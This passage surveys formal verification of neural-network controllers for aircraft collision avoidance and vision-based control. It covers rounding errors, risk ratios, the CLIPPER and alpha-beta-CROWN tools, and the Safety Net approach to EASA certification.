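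*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the full-precision network is the wrong target for verification because users run a different network. Checking the actual code is harder. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general software verification tools do not scale well to large networks, so practitioners either assume idealised arithmetic or only test. To make such tools easier to compare, the study provides test problems as complete C programs, each containing a network, a safety property and the libraries it needs.

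Jia and Rinard recommend modeling the rounding either exactly or conservatively. A reachability analysis could model it conservatively given an upper bound r on the rounding error in any score. Rounding cannot reverse the order of two scores whose true values differ by more than 2r, so the analysis would need to follow the best advisory and every other advisory whose score is within 2r of the best. This adds advisories only near decision boundaries, where many cells already contain more than one.

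Bak and Tran's method avoids part of the rounding problem because it only runs the network. Its results carry over to flight most directly when it uses the same code and processor as the aircraft, since the rounding is then the same.

### Worst cases and average risk

Aviation regulators have usually asked how much a system reduces risk, which is a different question from the one a closed-loop proof answers. The internationally accepted measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues report earlier estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it (a ratio of roughly 0.13), and about 62 if both carry it and respond (roughly 0.016).

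To estimate such a ratio, researchers generate encounters from a statistical model of real traffic. The models behind ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of the model draws the starting positions and speeds, and another determines how they change from one step to the next. Because the encounters reflect real traffic, common situations count for more than rare ones, which suits the aim of reducing accidents overall. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the traffic model. There may be too little data on new types of aircraft, in which case designers have to rely on expert judgement.

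Suppose that 1,000 of a million encounters would end in an NMAC without the system, and 100 do with it. The risk ratio is 0.1, regardless of whether the system caused some of those 100 or only failed to resolve them. A worst-case proof fails if even one of the 100 meets the proof's conditions. If none does, the proof can succeed even though all 100 NMACs still happen, so neither the risk ratio nor the proof can replace the other.

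The two can be combined, however. Let E be the event that an encounter meets every condition of the proof. No NMAC can occur in E, so

$$P(\text{NMAC}) \le P(\text{not } E).$$

A traffic model can estimate the right-hand side. For the existing proofs at fixed speeds, the estimate is 1, because the chance that two aircraft fly at exactly 186 and 142 ft/s is zero. These proofs therefore put no useful limit on the overall risk. A proof that covered ranges of speeds, turn rates and sensor errors, and held for 99% of encounters, would limit the probability of an NMAC to 1%. That limit is still far too high to be reassuring by itself, but simulations could then concentrate on the remaining 1% of encounters.

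The possibility of a hostile, faster intruder makes an unconditional safety proof impossible, but it hardly affects the risk ratio if such intruders almost never appear in real traffic.

### How far the tools reach

Newer verification tools can handle more complicated motion than the turns and climbs in the collision-avoidance studies. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduced CLIPPER, which analyses the network and the system's motion together. Many earlier tools bound the network's command and the system's motion separately, which loses much of the information about how one depends on the other.

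CLIPPER writes out all the steps up to T as one long calculation. It encloses each curved part of the motion, and each ReLU, between two straight lines or planes, and carries these bounds through the whole calculation. If the final bounds are too loose to prove the property, it can split the range of a state variable, even at a step in the middle of the encounter, or split a ReLU into its on and off cases. Each time, it estimates which split would tighten the bounds most. This approach is called branch-and-bound, and a graphics processor can work on many of the cases at once.

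Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for tools that verify neural network controllers. In four of them, the stated requirement is false, so no tool could prove it. The table gives results on the other eight for CLIPPER and for CORA, the strongest of the older tools in this comparison. A dash means the tool found no proof.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER (s) | CORA (s) |
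|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| TORA 1 (cart with a rotating arm) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – |

Difficulty does not depend only on the number of state variables. The docking problem has just four, and none of the tools solved it. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for an aircraft model with 12 state variables over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds, but the requirement in that problem is false. For the unicycle, two older tools that also use branch-and-bound took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds.

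CLIPPER was slower than CORA on the unicycle and navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER outputs each reachable set as a box, which fits poorly when the set rotates as the vehicle turns. The HorizontalCAS analysis had a similar difficulty with its boxes, so turning aircraft might also be difficult for CLIPPER. The framework also assumes a single network whose output directly controls the motion. It would probably need an extension to handle a collision-avoidance controller, which chooses the best of five scores and switches between dozens of networks. The comparison also replaces continuous motion with short straight steps, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

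A different approach avoids the growth in error over many steps by checking a condition on a single step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to do this with α,β-CROWN, a leading tool for checking networks. The user writes the requirement as an inequality F(x) > 0 that must hold throughout a box of states, where F can combine the controller, the motion and other networks. The tool finds a linear function that never exceeds F in the box:

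$$F(x) \ge a \cdot x + b$$

A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner of the box, so the minimum is easy to calculate. If the minimum is positive, the requirement holds in the whole box. Otherwise the tool splits the box into smaller ones, where straight lines fit the curves more closely, and repeats the calculation. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

One approach to a closed-loop proof is to check a barrier function, whose sign separates an invariant set from the states outside it. This check corresponds to the condition N(s) ∈ A(s), but someone still has to find a suitable function. Li and colleagues describe training the controller and the function together to make the final check easier, whereas the ACAS X networks had to copy an existing table.

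### Controllers that steer from images

The proofs for collision avoidance benefit from a controller with only a few inputs. A controller that steers using camera images has thousands, and no formula gives the image the camera will record in each state. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates a 96 × 96-pixel greyscale image from the physical state. A verification tool can then follow sets of states through this network, the controller and the resulting motion.

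Earlier artificial cameras also took random numbers as input to make their images more varied. A verifier has to allow for every value of those numbers, including combinations that produce images the real camera never would. Geng and colleagues removed the random inputs and trained their artificial camera to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller. They found those parts by covering small patches of the image and measuring how much the controller's command changed. The resulting bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from an artificial camera with random inputs.

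The four test tasks were a braking car, a pole on a cart, a swinging pendulum and a car in a valley. Each proof covers 20 steps, which is 2 seconds for the braking car and 0.4 seconds for the pole on a cart, whereas an encounter between aircraft can last more than a minute.

For the pole on a cart, the starting states varied in four dimensions. After 800 seconds on one processor, the method had proved either that the requirement held or that it failed for all but 8.18% of them. It chose each split of the starting region by simulating how much the split would change the controller's commands. Splitting the region equally in every dimension left 21.88% unresolved. One tool that gave tighter bounds took almost 15 minutes for a single box of starting states in this task, compared with about a second for the tool that Geng and colleagues chose.

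These proofs apply to the artificial camera. Geng and colleagues compared it with the real one from 20 starting states for each task. On average, the paths differed by less than 1% of the range of each state variable in three tasks, and by 4.45% for the braking car. An average does not rule out a rare image that causes a dangerous command. To extend the proof to the real camera, we would need to bound the largest possible difference and include that bound as a disturbance, as Lin and colleagues did for their taxiing aircraft.

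### Safety nets and certification

Since full proofs remain limited, some researchers have proposed making the controller easier to certify. For example, the Safety Net of Christensen and colleagues first checks whether it has a stored correction for the current state and uses the network only if it doesn't.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what it will expect from machine learning in aircraft, including limits on how much worse a network performs on new inputs than on its training data, and evidence that its behaviour is stable and robust. Statistical theory gives limits that are usually too loose to help with large networks. Christensen and colleagues instead rely on the stored corrections, which leave no error at any grid state. They argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives however poor the network is, because a worse network only needs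 a larger correction table.

The main drawback is memory use. The final version for HorizontalCAS takes 4.76 MiB, including 1.54 MiB for the corrections. VerticalCAS takes 222.83 MiB, almost all of it for corrections, although a more compact format could reduce the total to an estimated 20 MiB. Recent flight management computers have 512 MB of memory. Training took 77 hours for the horizontal system and 269 hours for the vertical one. A workstation needed less than a tenth of a millisecond for each advisory, so speed is not a problem.

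These figures come from much smaller problems than those in the real standards. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid covering the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. At the HorizontalCAS networks' average error rate of 0.35%, each network would need 4.2 million corrections. At 21 bytes per correction (four for each of five inputs and one for the advisory), that is about 88 MB per network, or 3.5 GB for 40 networks. Better compression or more accurate networks could reduce this rough total, but a full-scale Safety Net might not fit on the computers it is meant for.

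The guarantee does not apply between grid states. There, the controller uses the nearest grid state, whereas ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring scores, so the two can give different advice. An earlier version from 2021, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, covered the space between grid points. It divided the inputs into boxes and used verification tools to check that the network gave only advisories consistent with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed the check, or that the tools could not decide, went into the correction table. But that study covered only τ = 0 and one pair of speeds, with 304,000 boxes, and its networks took up at least 122 MB.

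Even a system that meets its specification may not prevent an accident. When a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, TCAS performed as intended, according to Katz and colleagues.

One advantage of rounding to the nearest grid state is that the controller gives a single advisory in each cell, which Bak and Tran's backward search requires. In principle, the search could check the closed loop of a Safety Net exactly as it would fly, without the gap between the rounded and original systems. Any proof would still depend on the same conditions on speeds, intruders and pilots.

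Certification draws on several kinds of evidence. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, went through simulation, 279 scripted test encounters and a nine-month evaluation in ordinary flights, which led to further changes. Once deployed, TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report each time they advise a manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators study these reports for problems. The reports could also show how often real encounters violate a proof's assumptions, for example because the intruder turns or the pilot responds late.
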